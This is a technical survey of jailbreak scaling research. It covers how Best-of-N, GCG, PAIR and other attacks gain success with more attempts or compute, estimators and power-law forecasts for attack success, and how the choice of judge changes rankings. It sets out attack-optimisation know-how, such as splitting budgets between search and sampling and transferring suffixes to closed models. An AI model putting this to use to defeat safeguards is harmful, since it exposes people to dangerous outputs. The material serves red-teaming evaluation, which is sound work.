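Best-of-N jailbreaking, unlike AmpleGCG and AdvPrompter, needs no training before it can produce many prompts for one request. It makes random changes to the request's spelling and capitals, sends the result to the target model, and tries again with new changes until the judge rates an answer a success or the attempts run out. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) allowed up to 10,000 attempts per request, which let them plot success over a very wide range of attempts.

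### Up to 10,000 attempts per request

The team used 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and sampled answers at temperature 1 from models that were current in 2024. GPT-4o judged each answer, and the team then read every answer it had flagged. They counted an answer as a success if it gave even incomplete information relevant to the harmful request.

| Attempts per request | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
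|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33.5% | 41.8% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 41.2% | 49.4% | 11.1% |
| 500 | 56.6% | 66.0% | 23.5% |
| 1,000 | 62.7% | 74.4% | 29.6% |
| 10,000 | 78.0% | 88.7% | 49.7% |

With a single unaltered attempt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the requests, or one in 159, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered none. To separate the effect of the random changes from that of the extra attempts, Hughes and colleagues also sent each unaltered request 500 times. Random changes succeeded 22 times as often as repetition on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.5 times as often on GPT-4o, which implies success rates for repetition of about 2.6% and 19%. The paper's text swaps these two models' results, judging by its full table of rates. Repetition was much less effective on Claude than it had been on Llama 2, where it succeeded on 83% of a milder set of requests.

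The random changes also make up for a lack of randomness in the target model. At a temperature of 0, repeating an unaltered request brought almost no extra successes, but altered requests still worked. Their final success rate was 0.7 percentage points lower than at a temperature of 1 on Claude 3 Opus and 27.7 points lower on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

A prompt that has worked once often fails the next time. When Hughes and colleagues sent each successful prompt 100 more times, it produced a harmful answer in about 20% of cases across text, images and audio. For text alone the average was 30%, ranging from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 78% is therefore the share of requests for which an attacker gets at least one harmful answer, not the share for which the attacker finds a reliable prompt.

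Still, these repeat rates look too high for pure luck, so some altered copies of a request are evidently much more likely to succeed than others. If every copy had the same chance and a request took about 1,000 attempts to break, the copy that broke it would work again only about once in 1,000 tries.

### Calculating the curve from saved attempts

Hughes and colleagues stopped working on a request at its first success. To draw a smooth curve, they repeatedly shuffled each request's recorded attempts and noted where the success fell. Going by their description, this overstates success at small budgets. A request that first succeeded on attempt 400 has a one-in-four chance of having its success shuffled into the first 100, although its first 100 attempts actually failed. No opposite error offsets this, because a request that succeeded on attempt 50 has only 50 recorded attempts and counts as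 a success at 100 in any order.

The error can be large. A request with a true success rate of 1% per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts, but the estimate from the reordered record averages 85%. This error probably makes the figures in the middle of the table too high, including the 41% at 100 attempts.

The reordering doesn't affect the success rate at 10,000 attempts, but stopping early can make that rate too low. When the judge wrongly flagged an answer, the run ended. If a human reader then rejected the answer, the request counted as a failure even though it had attempts left.

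A tester can avoid both problems by continuing after the first success and saving every result. Suppose a request has n saved attempts, of which c succeeded. The tester wants to know how often k attempts would have included at least one success. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. Of these choices, C(n − c, k) contain only failures, so the estimate for the request is

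1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and ASR@k is the average of this quantity over all requests.

If two of 10 saved attempts succeeded and k = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five attempts from the ten and 56 ways to choose five from the eight failures. The estimate is therefore 1 − 56/252, or 78%. A common shortcut is to put the observed rate, 2/10, into the independence formula, which gives 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%.

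| k | From saved attempts | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 38% | 36% |
| 5 | 78% | 67% |
| 8 | 98% | 83% |

The shortcut underestimates ASR@k on average because it samples the ten results with replacement, so it can count the same attempt twice. The formula with C(n, k) averages over every set of k distinct attempts. Each set is a run that could have happened, so the average is an unbiased estimate of the true ASR@k, however much the requests differ in difficulty. The attempts must be interchangeable, so the formula does not apply to attacks that learn from earlier refusals.

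In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trace the formula to a 2021 study of code-writing models by Chen and colleagues, who used it to estimate how often at least one of k programs would work. Feng, Liu and colleagues also note that n, the number of saved attempts, must be at least k, so 100 saved attempts give the curve only up to k = 100.

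### Why failures might follow a power law

Extrapolating to more attempts requires an assumption about the requests that haven't yet succeeded. These tend to be harder than average because the easy ones succeed early. If every request had the same chance of success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a rate of 41% at 100 attempts would imply 99.5% at 1,000, but Hughes and colleagues measured 63%.

Feng and colleagues assume that the chance of success per attempt, p, varies across requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. Its density is

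f(p) = p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1) / B(α, β)

where α controls how many requests have a chance near zero, β does the same near one, and B(α, β) is the constant that makes the total equal 1. A request survives k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k. Multiplying the density by this factor only raises the exponent of (1 − p) by k, so the average over all requests is another Beta constant divided by the first:

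1 − ASR@k = B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

For large k, this ratio is close to a constant times k^(−α), so the share of requests with no success falls by a factor of about 10^α with each tenfold increase in attempts. The reason is roughly that the requests with no success after k attempts are those with p below 1/k, and under a Beta distribution the share of requests with p below a small threshold x is proportional to x^α.

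To predict success at k attempts from a measured rate at n, Feng and colleagues cancel the unknown constant:

ASR@k = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/k)^α

Suppose ASR@100 is 40% and α is 0.3. At 1,000 attempts, the surviving share is 0.6 × 0.1^0.3, or 0.30, so the predicted success rate is about 70%. This prediction depends heavily on α, falling to 62% when α is 0.2 and rising to 76% when it is 0.4.

The tester estimates α by choosing the Beta distribution that makes the observed success counts most likely. This method allows for the noise in each count, so a request with no successes in 100 attempts can still have a small chance of success. The method also affects how a tester should divide a fixed budget of attempts. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely with about 10 attempts on each of 1,000 requests. When only 159 requests are available, they recommend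 using all of them and making more attempts on each.

### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

To test the method, Feng and colleagues ran 10,000 attempts on each of the 159 HarmBench requests without stopping at the first success. They used three attacks: random changes, as in the original study; ADV-LLM, a trained suffix generator; and Jailbreak-R1, a reasoning model that rewrites requests. With two target models and two judges, this made 12 combinations. For each, they drew 100 attempts per request from the full record, used them to predict ASR@1,000, and compared the prediction with the measured rate.

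The baseline was the shortcut formula, which inserts each request's observed rate and so gives a request with no successes in 100 attempts no chance at 1,000 either. These are four of the results, all with GPT-4.1-mini as the target:

| Attack | Judge | Measured ASR@1,000 | Baseline | Beta method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | HarmBench classifier | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | HarmBench classifier | 100.0% | 97.5% | 99.7% |
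| Random changes | HarmBench classifier | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| Random changes | GPT-4.1-mini | 88.6% | 67.0% | 82.5% |

Over all 12 combinations, the average error was 1.66 percentage points for the Beta method and 12.04 for the baseline. The paper's introduction gives the Beta method's average as 1.25, but the individual results average to 1.66. The Beta method's largest error was 6.05 points, in the last row of the table. Its prediction was too low in nine of the 12 cases, so a developer who relied on it would underestimate the danger more often than overestimate it.

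The Beta distribution fitted less well than the predictions might suggest. It passed a statistical test in nine of the 12 combinations, was borderline in one and failed in two. Starting from a measured rate probably helps the predictions, because errors in the fitted shape then affect only the extrapolation from 100 to 1,000 attempts.

A Beta distribution also gives every request some chance of success, so it predicts that the attack will eventually succeed on all of them. That would be wrong if a filter blocked certain requests every time. Feng and colleagues describe an extension for this case, in which a share π of requests can never succeed and the curve levels off at 1 − π. But a short test can't measure π, because requests that can never succeed look the same as very hard ones.

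### Attacks that change places

Two attacks can switch rank as attempts increase. This happened to TAP and random changes when He et al. raised the limit from 5 to 100 calls. Feng et al. found a switch after even fewer attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini with the HarmBench classifier, ADV-LLM had the higher success rate with one attempt, but random changes overtook it within 15 attempts. At 1,000 attempts, random changes reached 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM.

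The fitted distributions explain why:

| Attack | α | β | Implied average chance per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | 0.16 | 0.44 | 27% |
| Random changes | 0.37 | 2.14 | 15% |

ADV-LLM's values describe an attack that works almost every time on some requests and almost never on others, so more attempts raise its success rate only a little. Random changes rarely work as reliably, but they have a near-zero chance of success on fewer requests.

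Success curves can also be compared horizontally, by the number of attempts each method needs to reach the same success rate. Hughes and colleagues tested random changes to prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with and without a long prefix of examples in which a model complies with harmful requests. After 6,000 attempts, the success rate was 74% without the prefix and 89% with it. The gain looks much larger when measured horizontally, because the attack with the prefix reached 74% after 218 attempts, about a 28th as many.

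Under the Beta model, the number of attempts needed for a target rate τ is

k = n × [(1 − ASR@n) / (1 − τ)]^(1/α)

In the example with ASR@100 at 40%, reaching 95% would take about 400,000 attempts if α is 0.3 and about 6,300 if α is 0.6. The formula therefore implies that a smaller α requires more attempts, although Feng and colleagues write at one point that a small α means a modest budget is enough. They tested this calculation only on short extrapolations. Using 200 attempts per request, they predicted that three combinations would reach 95% after 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the actual numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

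### Two kinds of power law

Hughes and colleagues had already fitted a power law to their own curves, but to a different quantity:

−log(ASR@k) = a × k^(−b)

When ASR is close to 100%, −log(ASR) is nearly equal to the failure rate, so this formula and that of Feng and colleagues agree, but they diverge at lower rates. The table applies each formula to the rates that Hughes and colleagues measured at 100 and 1,000 attempts, and extends the resulting line to 10,000.

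| Target | Predicted from −log(ASR) | Predicted from the failure rate | Measured at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 76.3% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | 88.3% | 87.1% | 88.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.8% | 44.2% | 49.7% |

The version used by Hughes and colleagues does better on all three models, most clearly on Gemini, where success was lowest. The test isn't entirely fair to either formula, because reordering the attempts distorts the two starting points and a real forecast can't use data from runs that continued to 10,000 attempts. When Hughes and colleagues made forecasts for text using only the first 1,000 attempts, the average error was 4.4 points, and the forecasts consistently underestimated the models with the highest final rates.

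They traced part of the problem to requests that no attempt had broken, which their reordering treated as impossible to break. Assigning those requests a small chance of success reduced the error on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 3.3 to 0.9 points. For attacks with images, the same correction led them to overestimate the final success rate by 32 points on Claude and 26 on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Data on requests that have already been broken is of little use for estimating how hard the others are to break.

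### A possible exponential regime

Under some attacks, success may rise faster than any power law. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, compared plain harmful requests with requests that carried attack text from GCG or AutoDAN. Without attack text, repeated sampling followed a power law. With it, the weaker models' curves bent away from the power law, and the team fitted an additional exponential term:

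1 − ASR@k ≈ C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk)

They attribute the value of μ to the safest requests in the population. If some requests have a chance of success arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and only the power law remains. If the attack has some minimum chance per attempt of succeeding on even the safest request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks at least exponentially for all requests, and the exponential term dominates. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct showed this exponential behavior under attack, while the curve for a stronger model, GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to a power law.

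A small exponential term would be easy to miss in a short test. With μ at 0.001, it reduces the number of surviving requests, beyond the power law's reduction, by only about 10% over the first 100 attempts, but by a further 59% between 100 and 1,000 attempts.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) explains the exponential regime differently, as a result of testing a finite list of requests. Once the attack has broken nearly every other request, the remaining failure rate depends only on the hardest one, and any single request's chance of surviving k attempts, (1 − p)^k, falls exponentially. Biroli tested this by calculating the curve for random subsets of a 400-request set. The curve turned exponential later for larger subsets, as this explanation predicts.

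Biroli's result doesn't settle what happened in the other study. His experiments used random noise, and he says that his model doesn't cover attacks such as GCG. Both explanations predict that the exponential regime will appear sooner under a strong attack, because a strong attack also raises the hardest request's chance of success. Adding requests would help to distinguish them, because the start of the exponential regime should keep moving to larger k if the list's size causes it, but stay at the same k if there is a true minimum chance.

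The exponential regime is real for a fixed list, so the distinction hardly matters unless the list represents a larger population of harmful requests, which may include harder ones.

### An exponent that drifts

Biroli also disputes the power law itself. In his model, each request has a base resistance, and each random change adds an obstacle of random height. The chance of a harmful answer falls exponentially with the sum of the two. Across requests, the logarithm of the average chance then follows a bell curve, which has fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution. Each tenfold increase in attempts therefore succeeds on a larger fraction of the remaining requests than the one before, and the exponent keeps growing.

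He measured this on open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, mostly by adding noise to the numerical representation of the request instead of changing its letters. The exponent rose from about 0.1 at two altered prompts to more than 2 at several hundred. An early rise is also compatible with the Beta model, whose failures follow a power law only once k is well above β. The stronger evidence against that model is that the exponent showed no sign of settling and that the Beta model predicted results at large budgets less well.

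For that comparison, Biroli fitted the models to at most 100 altered prompts per request and predicted the share of requests that would survive up to 10,000. On two Qwen models, his predictions were off by a factor of about 1.2 on average, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta model. This matters little in practice on the smaller Qwen model, because fewer than one request in 1,000 survived past about 300 prompts, so even a factor of 1.7 changes the success rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. With a stricter judge, up to 43 of the 400 requests survived every prompt, and similar errors would change the success rate by several points. His predictions were still more accurate there.

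The choice of judge also limits what the main results show about harm. In a blind check, human readers found that only 14% of the answers Biroli's main judge had flagged on the smaller Qwen model were harmful, so most of the successes in those curves were false positives.

### Altered prompts and answers per prompt

An attacker with 1,000 attempts can send 1,000 altered prompts once each, or 10 altered prompts 100 times each. Biroli treats these as two separate budgets, N altered prompts and M answers to each. The chance that a request survives is

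[average over altered prompts of (1 − p)^M]^N

where p is now the chance for one particular altered prompt. ASR@(N, M) is one minus the average of this quantity over requests.

For a hypothetical request, one altered prompt in ten works half the time and the other nine never work, so the average chance of success per attempt is 5%. The attacker has 20 attempts.

| Altered prompts (N) | Answers per prompt (M) | Chance of at least one success |
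|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 64% |
| 2 | 10 | 19% |
| 1 | 20 | 10% |

For the same total number of attempts, spreading them over more prompts can never do worse, because it avoids using many attempts on a prompt that doesn't work. The benefit depends on how much the prompts vary in effectiveness. In Biroli's fits, extra answers were nearly as good as new prompts up to about 2 answers per prompt for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and about 15 for Gemma-2-9B, with diminishing returns after that. An attacker might still draw several answers per prompt if writing a new prompt took more effort than sampling another answer. A paper that reports ASR@1,000 without stating N and M omits a choice that can change the result severalfold.

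### How far a curve can be extended

The proposed shapes can match over the measured part of a curve and differ widely beyond it. The following hypothetical forecasts all start from an ASR@100 of 40% and an exponent of 0.3.

| Assumed shape | ASR@1,000 | ASR@10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, with 10% of requests unbreakable | 65% | 77% |
| Power law in the failure rate | 70% | 85% |
| Exponent that grows by 0.1 with each tenfold increase | 73% | 90% |
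| Power law with an exponential term (μ = 0.001) | 88% | Over 99.9% |

*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* proposes another curve, a saturating exponential, in which success rises and then levels off as the attacker uses more computation. Success would then have an upper limit, as it does when some requests are unbreakable.

Extrapolating the success curve to ten times as many attempts has reasonable support. Feng and colleagues extrapolated from 100 to 1,000 attempts with small errors, and Hughes and colleagues from 1,000 to 10,000 with larger ones. The evidence for extrapolating a hundredfold comes from Biroli's tests on mid-sized open models. None of these studies checked a forecast beyond 10,000 attempts, so the figure of 400,000 attempts for a 95% success rate is an untested calculation.

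Testers who need a success rate at 10,000 attempts can reduce the uncertainty by running the full budget on a random sample of the requests for which the first 100 attempts all failed. Requests on which the attack has already succeeded count as successes at any larger k, so the spread in the table comes entirely from the rest.

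## Dividing a fixed compute budget between search and sampling

Best-of-N sampling uses its whole compute budget to sample answers from the target model, and earlier attempts don't inform later ones. GCG uses nearly all of its budget to search for a better prompt, then samples one answer. Beyer and colleagues measured the results of dividing a fixed compute budget in ways that fall between these extremes.

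### Search steps and sampled answers

They describe an attack as T search steps, with n_t answers sampled from the prompt at step t. GCG's schedule of n_t values is (0, …, 0, 1), because only the last prompt gets an answer. Best-of-N's is (1, …, 1), with one answer to each altered prompt. They sorted 16 published methods this way, and most sample at most one answer per prompt. They write that all do, but their list includes two that can sample 50 or 100. They also separate answers submitted for evaluation from answers that only guide the search. REINFORCE-GCG, a version of GCG that learns from a judge's scores, samples three answers at every step but submits only one at the end.

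An attacker with budget B chooses T and the schedule to get the most harmful answer possible, subject to

sum over all steps of (cost of search step t + cost of its n_t answers) ≤ B

The team measures cost in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the additions and multiplications that a model performs. The usual approximation for running a model forwards is

operations = 2 × parameters × tokens read or written

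and working backwards through the model, as GCG does to find promising changes, costs twice as much. For Llama 3.1 8B, with 7.5 billion parameters in the calculation, a 256-token answer takes 2 × 7.5 billion × 256, or 3.8 trillion operations. The model also has to read the prompt, but it can store the result and reuse it for every answer to that prompt.

A search step costs far more than an answer:

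| Attack | Steps in the test | Trillion operations per step | Answers for the cost of one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 20 | 97 | 26 |
| BEAST (builds a suffix by beam search) | 40 | 220 | 58 |
| GCG | 250 | 330 | 87 |
| REINFORCE-GCG | 250 | 1,400 | 368 |
| AutoDAN (evolves hand-written templates) | 100 | 1,600 | 421 |

The last column follows from the paper's per-step costs. Its main text gives a slightly different range, from 35 to 392 answers.

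A 250-step GCG run therefore takes about 82,500 trillion operations, and generating its single answer takes 7 trillion, including reading the prompt. Sampling 500 answers instead of one would add only about 2% to the total.

### A hypothetical budget

Suppose one search step uses as much compute as generating 100 answers, and a test has 60 moderate requests and 40 hard ones. Without any search, each answer succeeds 1% of the time on moderate requests and never on hard ones. After 200 search steps, each answer succeeds 40% of the time on moderate requests and 2% of the time on hard ones. These numbers are hypothetical, and the table assumes that answers succeed or fail independently.

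| Attack | Answers | Cost, in answers | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified request | 1 | 1 | 0.6% |
| Unmodified request | 100 | 100 | 38.0% |
| Unmodified request | 20,001 | 20,001 | 60.0% |
| 200 search steps | 1 | 20,001 | 24.8% |
| 200 search steps | 100 | 20,100 | 94.7% |

When each method produces one output, search scores 24.8% and sampling scores 0.6%, but search uses 20,001 times as much computation. Limiting both methods to the same number of outputs puts repeated sampling at a disadvantage, because sampling uses all its compute to generate outputs, while search uses nearly all of its compute on work the limit doesn't count.

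With equal computation, repetition scores 60.0% and search scores 24.8% if search keeps its usual single answer. This comparison puts search at a disadvantage, because it uses computation to find a good prompt and then takes only one answer from it. Taking more answers from that prompt adds 0.5% to the computation and raises search to 94.7%, well above anything repetition can reach. A fair test at a fixed budget would let each method divide the budget in the way that suits it best.

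### Five attacks with every prompt saved

To test many divisions without rerunning the attacks, Beyer and colleagues ran each attack in its standard form and saved every intermediate prompt. They then sampled answers to each saved prompt at a temperature of 0.7, which let them calculate the result of any schedule afterwards. They used the five attacks in the table, the first 100 HarmBench requests and four open-weight models.

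Two of the models, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, had ordinary safety training. The other two had extra defences. Circuit Breakers, applied to Llama 3 8B, disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text. A "deeply aligned" Llama 2 7B had been trained to resume refusing after it had begun to comply.

The paper's main results are a gain of up to 37 percentage points at equal computation (the abstract writes "37%") and equal success with as little as a hundredth of the computation. Its separate figures for GCG and for unmodified requests show where such gains come from. The cost column in the table below gives computation for Llama 3.1 8B, relative to a 250-step run with one answer.

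| Search steps | Answers | Relative cost | Gemma 3 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 8B, Circuit Breakers | Llama 2 7B, deeply aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.5% | 32% | 44% | 4% | 4% |
| None | 1,000 | 4.6% | 45% | 61% | 9% | 9% |
| 5 | 50 | 2.2% | 44% | 46% | 7% | 4% |
| 250 | 1 | 100% | 20% | 37% | 2% | 4% |
| 250 | 50 | 100.2% | 87% | 79% | 11% | 52% |

Sampling 100 answers to the plain request worked at least as well on every model as GCG's full search with one answer, and used about 1/200 of the computation. But sampling 50 answers to the prompts from the full search gave the highest success rate on all four models. The difference was largest on the deeply aligned model, where 1,000 plain answers reached only 9%. On the model with Circuit Breakers, 250 steps of search added almost nothing to the success rate from sampling repeatedly.

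Going from 1 to 50 answers raised success by a median of about 25 points across all 20 pairs of attack and model, so the headline gain of 37 points is not typical. It is evidently not the largest gain in the paper either, since gains in this table reach 67 points. The gains ranged from 18 to 48 points on the two ordinary models, but were 10 points or less in eight of ten cases on the two defended models.

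Sampling also changed which model looked safer. GCG succeeded less often on Gemma than on Llama 3.1 with one answer (25% against 32%), but more often with 50 answers (73% against 65%). These rates come from the comparison of all five attacks. Its GCG figures differ from those in the table above, but both show the same reversal. The order did not reverse under the other four attacks, although the two models tied with one answer under REINFORCE-GCG.

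Two people checked 400 answers that the judge had marked as harmful, to see how far its mistakes inflated these gains. They agreed with the judge on 59% of the answers from the single-answer baseline and 54% of those from sampled runs with only one marked answer. Correcting for these errors lowered GCG's success rate on Llama 3.1 from 32% to 25% with one answer, but only from 65% to 62% with 50, because most successful runs contained several marked answers.

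That small correction is probably too optimistic. Answers to the same prompt resemble each other, so a judge that wrongly passes one may wrongly pass them all. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which audited automatic judges using 6,642 human labels, found that Best-of-N in particular gained from false positives. It also found that evaluations become more reliable with several graded answers per request, which partly supports the correction.

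### Where the search helps

Beyer and colleagues also used the saved prompts to check whether later prompts worked better than the first. Only GCG's and, to a lesser extent, PAIR's prompts improved consistently. AutoDAN's hand-written templates already worked well on the ordinary models at the first step, so its compute-heavy search had little room to improve on them. Some of the success attributed to iterative methods may therefore come from the extra answer they sample at each step.

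Where search helped, it mainly reduced refusals. The share of non-refusals that were seriously harmful stayed almost constant during GCG runs, except on the deeply aligned model. Once a prompt gets past refusal some of the time, finding a harmful answer by sampling more takes little compute.

The timing of those answers within the search mattered less. The team compared sampling them all at the end, evenly across the steps, and across a final block of steps. All three schedules beat the single-answer baseline by a wide margin and differed little from each other. Matching the baseline's harm with the least compute took 100 to 200 answers. For more harm, the best number was usually close to 500, the most the team tried, so the true optimum may be higher. The team found these optima on the same 100 requests it used to score them, so an attacker who had to choose a schedule in advance would probably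 do a little worse.

Scoring a single answer can also steer researchers away from useful search methods. GCG usually aims to make the answer start with a fixed, agreeable opening. Beyer and colleagues instead tried making the first word of the answer as unpredictable as possible. On Llama 3.1 after 250 steps, this did worse than the usual goal with one answer (29% against 37%) but better with 50 (84% against 79%). After only five steps, it reached 64% with 50 answers, compared with 46% for the usual goal.

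The same division problem arises inside Best-of-N. A new altered prompt for every attempt is the best choice when all attempts cost the same, but an extra answer to an old prompt takes less computation, because the model has already read the prompt. Biroli calculates the best number of answers per prompt, M, when N prompts cost

N × (r + M)

where r is the cost of reading a prompt relative to writing an answer. In one of his fitted examples, the best M is 1.3 when r is 0.1, 4.3 when r is 1 and 9.1 when r is 4. An attacker who pays for computation should therefore usually draw a few answers from each prompt.

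All these schedules are fixed before the attack starts. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) studies an adaptive alternative, in which a tester with a limited number of attempts chooses attacks from a library. Past success rates give a good starting order, and feedback during the test corrects it when the target or its defences change.

### Attacks compared by computation

Boreiko and colleagues had earlier included computation in a threat model, alongside their limit on improbable text and a safety-oriented system prompt. They count every operation needed to produce a jailbreak, including those of helper models and any judge the attack uses.

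They set no limit on this total, and one of their experiments shows how a limit could mislead. They ran the random search over added tokens against Llama 2 7B on 50 requests, with no filter and with two filters for unnatural text. One filter used word-pair counts. The other used Llama 2's probabilities, so the attacker had to run the model to check each candidate.

| Filter | Success rate | Median operations |
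|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 34 quadrillion |
| Word-pair counts | 62% | 52 quadrillion |
| Llama 2's own probabilities | 62% | 234 quadrillion |

A budget of 100 quadrillion operations would have cut short at least half of the runs against the last filter and made it look like the best defence. Boreiko and colleagues call this a false sense of robustness. Ehghaghi and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, that making attacks require a lot of compute can protect a model as well as making them fail. This is true if every attacker has to run the search, but the protection is much weaker if one person can run it and share a prompt that works for everyone.

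Ehghaghi and colleagues' 2026 benchmark compares three attacks on ten models by the computation needed to succeed on half of the requests. On three of those models, equal attempts and equal computation favour different methods:

| Target model | Measure | GCG | PAIR | Stock templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, after preference training | Success within ten steps | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| | Trillion operations to reach 50% | 521 | 80 | 41 |
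| Qwen2.5 7B | Success within ten steps | 73% | 97% | 94% |
| | Trillion operations to reach 50% | 400 | 39 | 23 |
| Qwen3 4B | Success within ten steps | 36% | 98% | 86% |
| | Trillion operations to reach 50% | Never reached | 31 | 21 |

PAIR succeeds most often within ten steps, but the templates reach a 50% success rate with less computation because writing them doesn't require a second model. GCG does badly on both measures, though ten steps is only 2% of the 500 it usually runs.

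Comparing models by operations can exaggerate how much better a larger model resists attack, because running a larger model takes more computation. Between the 0.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, the computation GCG needed to reach 50% rose twentyfold, but much of that increase came from running a model about 15 times as large. The larger model did resist better, as GCG's success within ten steps fell from 99% to 73%. Beyer and colleagues correct for model size by dividing operations by the number of parameters when they compare models.

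Studies that measure computation in the same unit still rank attacks differently. Boreiko and colleagues found that random search had the highest success rate for the computation it used and that PAIR did poorly. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* found that attacks which rewrite the prompt in ordinary language were generally more efficient than optimisation. Differences in target model, system prompt, judge and attack settings could all contribute to the disagreement. The hand-written template that Boreiko and colleagues' random search starts from could also contribute, because the total does not include the work of writing it.

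### What a count of operations leaves out

Boreiko and colleagues acknowledge that their method would count a list of ready-made jailbreak templates as requiring no computation, however much was used to create it. They argue that such jailbreaks have limited value because developers soon patch them, but a short useful life doesn't mean they took no computation to create.

Researchers also differ on whether to count the judge's computation. Ehghaghi and colleagues count it. Their 8-billion-parameter judge reads about 2,000 tokens per verdict, which takes about 32 trillion operations, several times as many as an answer from a target of the same size. Most of the computation they count for a template attack on such a target is therefore judging. Beyer and colleagues' compute formula leaves out judging the sampled answers, although an attacker with 500 of them has to find the harmful one. Drawing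 500 answers adds about 2% to the computation of a 250-step GCG run, and judging them at 32 trillion operations each would raise that to about 22%. A smaller judge would use less compute, and sampling would still use little compared with search, but the optimal number of answers could fall.

For closed models, the number of operations is unknown because developers generally do not publish the model's size or how they run it. For this reason, He and colleagues count calls to the target and separately record calls to the attacker's own model. One method, ReNeLLM, needed an average of only 3.9 target calls per request when allowed up to 100, but it can rewrite a prompt up to ten times before sending it. No method that used an attacker model was the most efficient in both kinds of call. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), which plots success against average tokens per query, lists ReNeLLM among the efficient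 methods.

A token count is closer than a call count to what a customer pays for. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) fixes the total number of tokens and tests whether to spend them on more attempts or on more harmless text around each request. Longer prompts with fewer attempts worked better at every budget it tested. As He and colleagues concede, their count of calls leaves out token use, price and the work of writing templates.

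Ehghaghi and colleagues reply that energy, time and money all follow from operations once the hardware or contract is known. That is true when every operation has the same price. Otherwise, the attack that uses fewer operations may cost more.

Detection can reverse the comparison. Going by Beyer and colleagues' measurements, 500 answers take about as much computation as six GCG steps. On a hosted model, getting those answers would mean sending 500 harmful requests that the provider can see. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left proprietary models out of its audit partly because submitting harmful material for judging often led to account suspensions.

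GCG needs access to a model's weights, so an attacker targeting a closed model has to search on an open one and then send the resulting prompt to the closed model. The provider therefore can't see the search, which uses most of the compute. When Ehghaghi and colleagues simulated this by transferring suffixes from a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to an 8-billion-parameter one, 15% of requests succeeded, and the success rate levelled off as the search continued. Even unlimited computation on the small model might not have made the remaining requests succeed.

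Testers can record each resource separately and let readers choose the unit. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), an open-source toolbox for such tests, tracks queries, time and operations, and can evaluate the prompt at every step.

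## Eight attacks scored by three judges under changed attempt limits

Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using the same 50 AdvBench requests, and scored the answers with three judges. The attack that ranked first under two judges came last under the third. When they changed the number of answers allowed for two of the attacks, those two also swapped places.

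The first judge is a keyword check for refusal phrases. The second is the classifier from the Generation Exploitation study, which receives only the answer that a separate scoring model picks. The third is Qwen3-30B, a general-purpose language model that scores every answer.

### Answers that help nobody

The Qwen3 judge follows instructions from StrongREJECT, a benchmark that measures whether an answer would be of use to an attacker. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, have a language model decide whether an answer is a refusal and then rate how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1,

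score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A useless answer therefore scores zero, just like a refusal. Nguyen and colleagues counted scores above 0.5 as successes.

A published claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked 43% of the time on GPT-4 helped prompt the benchmark. When Souly and colleagues tried it, the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They then compared automatic judges with human ratings of 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, a search for refusal phrases scored the answers 0.484 too high on average, compared with 0.012 for the StrongREJECT instructions. The phrase search also tended to rank the attacks in the wrong order. Its ranking of attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, compared with 0.85 for StrongREJECT.

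Their explanation is that attacks which prevent refusals also tend to make the model's answers worse. To test this, they ran 37 attacks on Dolphin, a model without safety training, so a lower score had to come from a worse answer. The attacks that were best at preventing refusals in other models tended to get the worst answers from Dolphin. These attacks also tended to lower GPT-4o's marks on ordinary exam questions.

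### Three judges, three rankings

The table shows the results of Nguyen and colleagues' main test, averaged over the three target models.

| Attack | Answers offered for scoring | Keyword check | Classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 4 | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 3 | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting (the target model rephrases the request) | 5 | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
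| DeepInception (a story within a story) | 1 | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 1 | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
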